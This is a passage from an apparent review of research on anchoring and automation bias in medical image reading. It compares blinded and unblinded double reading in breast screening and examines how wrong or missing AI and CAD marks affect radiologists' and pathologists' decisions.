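Most of the doctors preferred to receive the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. Those who had said earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all still shifted their interpretations in much the same way as the others, according to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Asking clinicians whether a colleague's report affects them is therefore unlikely to reveal how much it does.

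This is stronger evidence than the experiment with random numbers, because many more doctors took part and they made a full diagnosis from real biopsies. But it measures only the effect of seeing an earlier diagnosis. The harm in practice also depends on how often first diagnoses are wrong and how often they prevent an error the second doctor would have made alone. Elmore and colleagues recommend blinding when the purpose is an independent diagnosis.

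### What second readers copied in English screening

In a much larger study of routine screening, Cooper and colleagues analysed data on 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision for 34% of the women. Second readers could normally see the first decision in 23 centres and normally could not in 14, while practice varied within the other six. All centres arbitrated disagreements.

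The researchers modelled how often the second reader recalled a woman, depending on the first reader's decision. The figures below are for women attending their first screen.

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, not blinded | Second reader recalls, blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Second readers who could see that the first reader had recalled a woman were about five percentage points more likely to recall her themselves. Seeing that the first reader had passed the images as normal made no measurable difference.

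One reason for this asymmetry may be that a recall gives the second reader much more information. In the blinded group, about 16% of the women whom the first reader recalled had cancer, compared with 1.1% of all the women and 0.3% of those whom the first reader passed. A second reader expects nearly every mammogram to be normal, so a colleague's "normal" hardly changes her expectations. A recall also comes with more detail, because *Breast screening*, the NHS guidance, requires a reader who recommends further assessment to enter a reason, which all the readers share. Overruling a colleague's recall also means risking a missed cancer that someone else had seen.

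The overall recall rate is a poor test for copied misses, though, because cancers that the first reader overlooked are so rare that second readers could miss many more of them without noticeably changing the 2.3%. A more direct check is to count the cancers that second readers added, by subtracting those that first readers detected from the screening total in the counts published by Cooper and colleagues. Second readers added 0.76 cancers per 1,000 women when they were blinded and 0.79 when they were not. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without. These data therefore show that second readers copied recalls, but there is no sign that they copied misses.

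When a second reader copies a colleague's decision to recall a woman, the case usually skips arbitration, so she faces further tests without a third opinion. Second readers disagreed with the first reader's recall in 38.6% of cases when they were blinded to it and in 33.0% when they were not. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when the second reader was not.

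The positive predictive value was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. The figure of 22.4% given earlier for the blinded group is slightly higher because it also counts recalled women whose cancer was found only later. With blinding, the centres recalled about 4.5 women for every cancer they found, compared with 4.9 without it. Cancer detection was similar in the two groups.

The centres chose whether to blind their readers, so other differences between centres could explain part of this. Cooper and colleagues found that when second readers were blinded, they recalled 0.45 percentage points fewer women, but first readers also recalled 0.26 points fewer. Copying cannot explain the difference among first readers, because they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or a different population, or first readers may have behaved differently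 because they knew whether a colleague would see their decision.

The difference between 74.7% and 69.8% is harder to explain this way. If readers at the blinded centres were simply less inclined to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of those the first reader had passed, and they did not. The lower recall rate with blinding also held in the six centres that used both methods. The evidence that unblinded readers copy some recalls is therefore fairly good, but the size of the benefit from blinding is uncertain.

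Services could also catch copied recalls by arbitrating cases that both readers want to recall, as some English centres do. The European Commission's initiative on breast cancer (ECIBC) found no published articles on a similar arrangement, in which readers hold a consensus discussion even when both recall a woman.

### Why blinding had a different effect in the Netherlands

A Dutch study was better designed to isolate the effect of blinding because it compared different months in the same screening programme, whereas the English comparison was largely between different centres. Between July 2009 and July 2011, the programme, in the south of the Netherlands, alternated each month between blinded and unblinded second reading, and the researchers collected results for 87,487 mammograms.

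The programme had no arbitration at the time and recalled any woman either reader wanted to recall. Cooper and colleagues summarise the results as follows.

| | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| False-positive recalls, share of all women | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Blinding improved sensitivity, but more healthy women underwent tests. For example, ultrasound-guided needle biopsies with benign results rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens. Screening itself found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women with blinding and 6.5 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for better detection therefore comes from the sensitivity figures, which also count cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result.

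Blinding was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England. Differences in arbitration explain much of this, because blinded readers disagree more often. In the Dutch programme every disagreement led to a recall, while in England a third reader or a group could decide against recall.

Dutch and English second readers also seem to have copied different decisions. A Dutch second reader could not overturn a first reader's recall, so seeing the first decision could change the outcome only when that decision was "normal". Unless first readers changed their own habits from month to month, the lower recall rate without blinding means that second readers were deferring to "normal" decisions. The English data do not show this deference. The Dutch readers had no arbitration, which may be part of the reason. A Dutch reader who disagreed with a colleague's "normal" decision was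 solely responsible for sending the woman for tests, while an English reader could leave the final decision to someone else.

The Dutch researchers later estimated the effect of arbitration by asking a third reader to judge the disagreements retrospectively. The recall rate would have been 2.2% with blinding and 2.3% without, so most of the extra recalls would have disappeared. Sensitivity would have been 76% with blinding and 72.7% without. Blinding's advantage in sensitivity would have shrunk from almost eight percentage points to about three, because the third reader also dismissed some of the extra cancers found with blinding.

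Arbitrating only some disagreements may avoid part of that loss. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered only disagreements over low-suspicion findings, which Dutch screening labels BI-RADS 0. In their analysis, arbitrating these cases lowered the recall rate without lowering the cancer detection rate or sensitivity, whether or not the second reader was blinded.

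These results have influenced practice unevenly. A screening region in the southern Netherlands switched from unblinded to blinded double reading in 2015, according to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management*. In England, the NHS guidance cites the Dutch finding that blinding raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and leaves the choice to each service. European guidelines once recommended blinding, but Cooper and colleagues note that the 2020 version made no recommendation except for research studies.

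### Warning signals from radiographers

An earlier opinion can also come from someone other than the two official readers. In the Dutch programme, the radiographers who take the mammograms check them for anything suspicious. If they find something, the radiologist normally receives a warning signal when opening the images. To test whether these signals help, Tanya Geertse and colleagues hid them from the radiologists in alternate months between September 2017 and May 2019.

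AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports that, among 109,596 women, showing radiologists the signals during the reading led to more recalls and no measurable gain in cancers found. Radiologists recalled 2.4% of women when they could see the signals and 2.1% when they could not. They detected 6.4 and 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, respectively, and the positive predictive value was 26.2% and 30.6%.

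Radiographers' flags influenced radiologists most when the images were least clear. Radiographers flagged 2.5% of mammograms in both groups. Radiologists recalled 21% of the flagged women for a low-suspicion finding when they could see the flags, compared with 12% when they could not. They recalled about 4% for a finding in the most suspicious category either way. Radiologists evidently recognised the obvious cancers without help, and seeing the flags mainly led them to recall women they might not otherwise have recalled.

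Radiologists did not seem to be less careful with women whom a colleague had not flagged. They recalled 1.4% of these women when they could see the colleague's flags and 1.3% when the flags were hidden. As in England, a colleague's flag influenced the next reader more than the absence of one.

The hidden signals still contained useful information. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the flagged mammograms that had not led to a recall. These reviews led to 51 further recalls and 19 cancer diagnoses in the group with hidden signals, compared with two recalls and one diagnosis in the other group. Without those 19 cancers, the detection rate would have been 6.2 per 1,000 instead of 6.5. Geertse and colleagues therefore suggest showing the signal immediately after the radiologist records a decision, so that she can reconsider it, but they did not test this procedure. They also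 had no data on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, and the study was too small to exclude a modest effect on detection.

### Residents' preliminary reports

In many teaching hospitals, a resident (a doctor training in radiology) writes a preliminary report overnight and a senior radiologist reviews it the next morning. The senior radiologist usually knows the resident's conclusion, so this resembles unblinded double reading with the less experienced reader going first.

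*Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, a review of residents' overnight reports, notes that many studies have found low rates of disagreement between the preliminary and final reports. The residents may have been right, or the senior radiologists who wrote the final reports may have repeated their mistakes. To find out which, researchers would have to hide the preliminary reports from some of the senior radiologists, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The Scottish results suggest that senior readers defer less to junior colleagues than junior readers do to senior ones, but those results come from a different task.

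### What blinding should leave visible

Clinicians also make mistakes when they know nothing about a patient. Onder and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman with a worsening cough. A radiologist read her chest CT as showing the remains of a tumour and damage from radiotherapy, but she had never had cancer or radiotherapy. When her doctor pointed this out and mentioned her heavy exposure to smoke from burning biomass, the radiologist recognised a lung disease caused by the smoke. The clinical history also brought radiologists closer to the expert panel's verdict in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

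Earlier images are just as useful. Health Imaging's *Radiologists report fewer false positives when they have access to prior mammograms* describes a study in which eight radiologists read 72 mammograms twice, six months apart. They had the women's earlier mammograms in the first session and only the current ones in the second. With the earlier images, they made fewer false-positive judgements and found just as many cancers. Because all eight had the earlier images in the first session, other changes over the six months could have contributed to the difference. The benefit is still plausible, because a finding that has not changed for years is usually harmless.

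Earlier images and a clinical history add evidence that is not in the current images, but a colleague's conclusion mostly does not. A service can therefore hide the conclusion and leave the rest visible. This approach is consistent with the NHS guidance, which makes blinding optional but says that readers should have any earlier mammograms the service holds and an automatic alert about symptoms.

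Earlier written reports are harder to classify because they mix facts, such as biopsy results, with opinions. Chotai and colleagues advise radiologists to approach each case independently before reading previous reports, which delays the information without withholding it. They do not test this advice.

Blinding also takes up arbiters' time. De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two readers always agree. They estimated that a pair with a kappa of 0.4 would send 36 more cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.8. They found no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection rate, but many pairs had read too few mammograms for a reliable estimate, and the researchers had no data on cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

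They also suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first decision so they can learn from experienced colleagues, but these readers appear to be the most likely to defer to it. A service could keep most of the educational benefit by showing them the first reader's decision after they have recorded their own. The same approach is possible when one of the two readers is an AI system.

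## What readers do when the AI gives a wrong assessment

Like a colleague, an AI system can lead a reader to a wrong conclusion. Its influence is easier to study because researchers can choose in advance which cases get a wrong answer and then count the commission errors.

### Wrong BI-RADS suggestions from a simulated AI

Later researchers often start from the experiment in Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists each assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

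The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammography | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
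| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category only a fifth of the time, and the most experienced a little under half the time. Dratsch says in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that the team had expected an effect on less experienced readers but was surprised to find one among the experts.

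None of the groups simply copied the AI, since all three rejected nearly a fifth of its correct suggestions. But the least experienced radiologists rated their own BI-RADS skills at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at a median of 9, although the AI was right in only 38 of the 50 cases.

The fall from about 80% to about 20% doesn't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't compared these results with how the same radiologists read the same mammograms alone. If the least experienced group would have been right half the time without help, correct suggestions added about 30 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have been right 70% of the time, correct suggestions added only about 10 points and wrong ones took away about 50. The two sets of mammograms may also have differed in difficulty.

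The score also treats every wrong category alike. Choosing category 2 instead of 1 counts as a mistake, even though both categories mean that nothing looks suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it cannot show how often this would happen in a clinic.

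### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Cerebral aneurysms are bulges in the brain's arteries that can rupture and bleed dangerously. Nine radiologists looked for them on 20 scans, once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the AI for half of the scans, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one normal feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. As in the mammography experiment, the radiologists first saw a few sample cases in which the AI was right.

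The radiologists rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly not present) to 4 (certainly present). Three were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology. Without AI, they gave the lowest rating to the sections the AI had falsely marked in 19 of 30 readings, but in only 7 when they could see the AI's marks. For three fully qualified general radiologists, the number fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. For three neuroradiologists, it was 19 both times.

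The false marks would also have affected patients. The residents recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings with AI and for 9 without it. Some of that caution is understandable, because many of the radiologists said missing an aneurysm was much worse than raising a false alarm. But false alarms would be common in practice. Kim and colleagues cite a typical sensitivity of 91.2% and specificity of 83.5% for such software. If 2% of people have an aneurysm, the software would raise a false alarm on about 16% of all scans, and only about one in ten flagged scans would show a real aneurysm.

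The same residents also gained the most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The radiologists as a whole found more aneurysms with AI, with no change in specificity, and took 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. A hospital that looked only at these overall results would not notice that its residents were ordering unnecessary scans.

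These results come from three people in each group. The reference standard was also imperfect, because two senior neuroradiologists used the same type of scan to decide which findings were real, and a more definitive test was available for only one patient.

### An AI that was often wrong about broken bones

The AI in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) had performed well in the laboratory but did poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. It was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment, and it gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three randomly chosen examinations of an arm or hand. They first decided alone whether anything was abnormal, then saw a coloured map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict and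 percentage confidence.

| | Accuracy before AI feedback | Accuracy after all AI feedback | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Wrong AI feedback reduced the students' accuracy by more than twice as many percentage points as the qualified radiographers'. However, Rainey and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of feedback only when the AI was right, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Accuracy was low throughout, perhaps partly because 40 of the 94 participants viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone.

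These data also show that comparing only aided readings can be misleading. For students and qualified radiographers combined, accuracy after feedback was 62.6% when the AI was right and 57.5% when it was wrong, a gap of about five points. But correct feedback had raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback had lowered it by 4.8. The participants found the examinations that the AI got wrong easier, which hid most of the effect. In the mammography experiment, a difference in difficulty could have distorted the gap in either direction.

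### Right category, wrong treatment

Attaching right and wrong advice to the same cases also rules out differences in difficulty. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used 15 fictional breast imaging cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked and edited. Each case had one version with a plausible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Twenty radiology residents each saw one randomly chosen version of every case, assigned a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next.

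The residents recommended the right management in 84.0% of readings when the AI's estimate was correct and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Nearly all of the difference came from the ten residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the AI gave a falsely low risk for a cancer, these junior residents managed only 48% of cases correctly, compared with 92% when its estimate was right. The accuracy of the ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

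When residents chose the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied in 19.4% of those readings. Some of these errors may be ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence, since a resident can categorise a case correctly and mismanage it without misleading advice. Management, such as a biopsy or a wait of several months, matters more to a patient than the category, so an experiment that scores only categories can miss the more serious error.

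The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, so the experiment tests how people weigh a risk estimate against findings already described to them. That is easier than deciding whether a faint shadow is real. Like the mammography experiment, it had no unaided readings, so it shows how the residents' assessments differed after right and wrong advice, but not how far either kind of advice moved them from their own judgement.

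### Tumour-cell estimates, with and without a countdown

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure in their experiment, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first without AI and later with it. Pathologists make these estimates before genetic testing because a test needs enough tumour DNA to work. If they overestimate the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

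In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell-detection program that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest, some of which came from other sources.

The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common kind of genetic test. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, a participant moved their estimate across the cut-off to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so negative consultations made up 7% of the readings with AI.

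The AI reduced the average error, but more of the changes that could have affected a patient's genetic test were harmful than helpful. Both can be true because most estimates can move closer to the truth without crossing the 25% cut-off, while a small move in the wrong direction can cross it if the estimate is already close.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% for an image one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many judgements would have changed anyway.

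The same problem affects the estimate of anchoring. In the study's model, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. But the AI's weight would probably have been positive even if participants had ignored the AI, because their new estimates and the AI's would both tend towards the true percentage. The weight of 0.44 therefore probably overstates the AI's influence.

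Participants seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Looking at the image again would also produce some of this difference, but the result suggests that participants resisted poor advice without fully disregarding it.

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more common, with 19 occurring under a countdown and 19 without one. But the estimates in these cases were further from the truth with a countdown, by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Participants also relied more on the AI under time pressure. Its weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own judgment fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The increase in reliance was statistically significant on a related measure. The increase in error is less certain, because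 it comes from two sets of 19 readings that varied widely.

### False marks that made readers more accurate

Wrong AI output does not always mislead readers. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 14 of the cases had false-positive marks. The readers correctly judged a median of 21% of these to be normal without AI and 39% with it. In this experiment, the AI harmed readers' performance on cancers that it had not marked.

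The software's display may explain why false marks helped. It marks any area with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and shows the score. One normal mammogram had marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, but only two did when they could see the marks. A reader who is already worried about an area may take a score of 35 as evidence against cancer, even though researchers count the mark as a false positive.

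These cases were also unusual because the readers had wrongly recalled most of them without help. A false mark can do little further harm when the reader already wants to recall the woman. In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly not present". The order of the readings may also have contributed, because everyone read without AI first.

### Who follows wrong advice

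Experience is the most consistent influence. Less experienced readers were more affected by wrong advice in the experiments with mammograms, brain scans, bone X-rays and written cases. Rosbach and colleagues also divided readers into four bands of experience and found that reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each step up. The pattern could have several causes. Experienced readers are more often right on their own, they may be better at recognising a bad suggestion, and they may be less willing to change their minds, in which case they would also reject more good advice.

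This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that years of experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. But they measured the overall effect of right and wrong AI advice together among practising radiologists, whereas the experiments with wrong advice mostly compare trainees with specialists. Trainees can lose more when the AI is wrong and gain more when it is right, as the residents did with aneurysms, and these losses and gains may partly cancel out in the overall effect.

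The extent to which experience protects readers is much less clear. Radiologists with 11 years of mammography experience chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions, while residents in their fourth and fifth years were almost unaffected by wrong risk estimates. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of this contrast than differences between the readers. The radiologists had to pick one exact category from an image, and some of them might have picked a wrong one unaided. The residents had a written description to check the estimate against, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted any category within the correct group (benign, intermediate or malignant) as correct. The senior residents also recognised that the wrong estimates were poor and gave them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior residents.

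Pathology experts who had been more confident when reading alone relied slightly less on the AI, although this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who felt more confident with the AI in view relied on it more. Confidence may lead people to accept advice, but agreeing with the AI could equally have made these experts confident. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten Romanian residents, supports the second explanation. With AI output, the residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings and their BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues point out that when only their confidence changed, the residents usually gave trust in the AI as the reason, not anything new they had seen in the image.

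The experiment with tumour cells is the main evidence on time pressure in image reading, and research in other fields has mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation when they had little time and another in which they relied on it less. A ten-second countdown is also a poor model of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from a long list of patients and readers can choose which ones to spend more time on.

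Wrong advice presumably does the most harm in difficult cases, where readers have little evidence of their own to weigh against it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Among the radiology residents, the odds of following a wrong estimate were about twice as high for intermediate cases as for malignant ones, but with only 20 residents, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.

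### Why the rates run from 7% to more than a third

Published rates of automation bias differ so much that they can seem to contradict one another. They mostly measure different things.

| Experiment | Cases in which the AI was wrong | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images | Correct judgements that became wrong, as a share of all readings with AI | 7% |
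| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | Fall in accuracy after wrong feedback | 10 percentage points (students), 4 (qualified) |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half | Difference in correct management between right and wrong estimates | 32 percentage points (junior), 1 (senior) |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | Fall in "certainly not present" ratings for false marks | 40 percentage points (residents), 0 (neuroradiologists) |
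| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Wrong categories when the suggestion was wrong | 80% (least experienced), 55% (most experienced) |

The result of a Milan experiment falls between these extremes. Radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

Different denominators could explain most of the gap between 7% and a third. Rosbach and colleagues divided their 38 negative consultations by all 560 readings, including those in which the AI was on the correct side of the cut-off and could not have caused a negative consultation. If, for example, the AI was on the wrong side for four of the 20 images, 112 readings would have included wrong advice, and the 38 negative consultations would be 34% of those.

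Error rates also depend on how errors are defined and how many answers are possible. A negative consultation requires an initially correct judgement, so it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. The mammography experiment's figures include these people, which is one reason the figures are so high. Radiologists also had more ways to be wrong because they chose among several categories, whereas pathologists could err only by crossing a single cut-off.

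The choice of cases has a similar effect. The Romanian residents used a commercial AI system on 112 consecutive patients. They had initially placed two-thirds of the breasts in the two lowest categories, where there was usually little to reconsider. They changed their category in 9.7% of readings, including changes for the better. Of the breasts that an expert panel considered suspicious, the residents rated 72.0% as suspicious at first and 82.3% after using the AI. They could also see their earlier answers, which may have discouraged them from making changes.

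One can estimate the harm in a clinic by multiplying the share of cases in which the AI is wrong by the share of those that the reader would have got right alone, and by the share of those in which she switches to the AI's answer. If she would have got 80% of the AI's wrong cases right alone and switches in 40% of those, an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases would turn 9.6% of all readings from right to wrong. An AI that is wrong in 5% of cases would do so in 1.6%.

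That calculation assumes that how readers respond to a wrong assessment doesn't depend on how rare wrong assessments are, which may not be true. The radiographers and students in the experiment with bone X-rays rated their trust in AI at about 4 out of 5 before they began and about 3.3 after three examinations with an unreliable system. Someone who uses a better system may go weeks without seeing it make an obvious mistake, and could become more likely to accept its next wrong assessment.

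## What radiologists miss when the AI marks nothing

An AI system can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. If the software is meant to mark suspicious areas, she may treat an unmarked area as already checked. She may then stop searching sooner and never look at the tumour, or she may notice it but decide that it is harmless because the software did not mark it. Both are omission errors, but a more thorough search would prevent only the first. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could not distinguish these errors because it gave radiologists a suggested category for every case.

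### Cancers that early software left unmarked

The first good evidence of such errors in radiology came from studies of CAD. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied a system called R2 ImageChecker in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). In an earlier evaluation, the system had marked about 90% of cancers, but it also averaged two marks per case. In a British trial, 50 readers had assessed 180 cases with and without it, and CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. However, the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how its misses affected the readers.

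Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of these: nine had no marks, and 11 had marks only in the wrong place. Twenty readers from the original trial assessed the new cases with CAD. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were simply very difficult. To check, the researchers asked 19 other readers to assess the same cases without CAD.

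| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no marks. After six experienced readers reviewed the cancers, the researchers excluded six that seemed undetectable on a mammogram, which raised the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with CAD and 54% without.

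The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer women of every kind, even those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Subtracting the nine-percentage-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones roughly allows for this. That leaves 16 points, which general reluctance does not easily explain.

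The readers had reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In each 60-case set in the original trial, the software had left only one or two cancers unmarked, along with 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set it left nine cancers and 18 normal cases unmarked, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

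Alberdi and colleagues also reanalysed the original trial and found signs that readers dismissed things they had seen. When readers had been unsure about a normal case without CAD, they tended to move towards "no recall" with it. The manufacturer had designed the software to draw attention to abnormalities, not to classify them, but readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that a doubtful finding was harmless. Because so many marks were false, readers may often have found the absence of a mark more informative than a mark.

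### Which readers CAD helped and which it hindered

The trial found no effect on average, but benefits and harms could have cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for them in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* by classifying the cancers and the readers. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They scored each reader's unaided ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right.

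CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less able readers on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the sensitivity of the six most able readers on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% CI 3.4 to 25.7). Able readers are more likely to find a difficult cancer alone, so CAD can make them miss cancers that less able readers would probably have missed anyway. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that experience protects readers from wrong advice, although it seems to.

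The result for the six most able readers is uncertain. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs after looking at the data, and they identified the most able readers from the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones. These six readers found 40% of the difficult cancers without CAD, compared with 29% for everyone else, but only about 26% with CAD. Much of that fall could be regression to the mean, which Yu and colleagues warned about. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to their sensitivity.

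Their data also show why readers can easily put too much weight on a missing mark. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Suppose a reader thinks a faint spot has a 10% chance of being cancer, then sees that the software has not marked it. If she assumes the software finds 90% of all cancers and never marks a harmless spot, she would lower her estimate to about 1%. But if a cancer this faint would be one of the difficult ones, of which the software misses 73%, she should lower it only to about 7.5%. The mistake is a form of signal dependence neglect, because the faintness that makes her unsure also makes the software likely to miss the cancer.

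### CAD in routine practice

American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), and insurers paid for it, before anyone knew how it would affect screening. In *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), Fenton and colleagues studied 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), Lehman and colleagues examined more than 600,000 mammograms and found that sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Among radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

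Neither study randomised women or radiologists, and neither isolated the cancers the software missed. Omission errors could explain why sensitivity did not improve, but so could readers ignoring correct marks among all the false ones. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane blames both CAD itself and the way people evaluated it, introduced it and read alongside it.

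Newer AI misses fewer cancers and makes fewer false marks, but it still misses some cancers. Healthcare in Europe reports Korean research in which AI missed up to 14% of invasive breast cancers. Many systems also rate the examination as a whole, so a mammogram without marks may come with an explicit "low risk" label. Better software should cause fewer omission errors in total, but if radiologists rely on it more, each remaining miss could be harder to catch.

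### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

A group led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham measured how readers were affected when a current AI system missed cancers, while also tracking the readers' eyes. This was the experiment by Taib and colleagues in which false marks made readers more accurate, and *Radiology* published the full results in July 2026. The ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and then with AI. Lunit's software had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14. Of the 20 normal cases, 14 had false marks and six had none.

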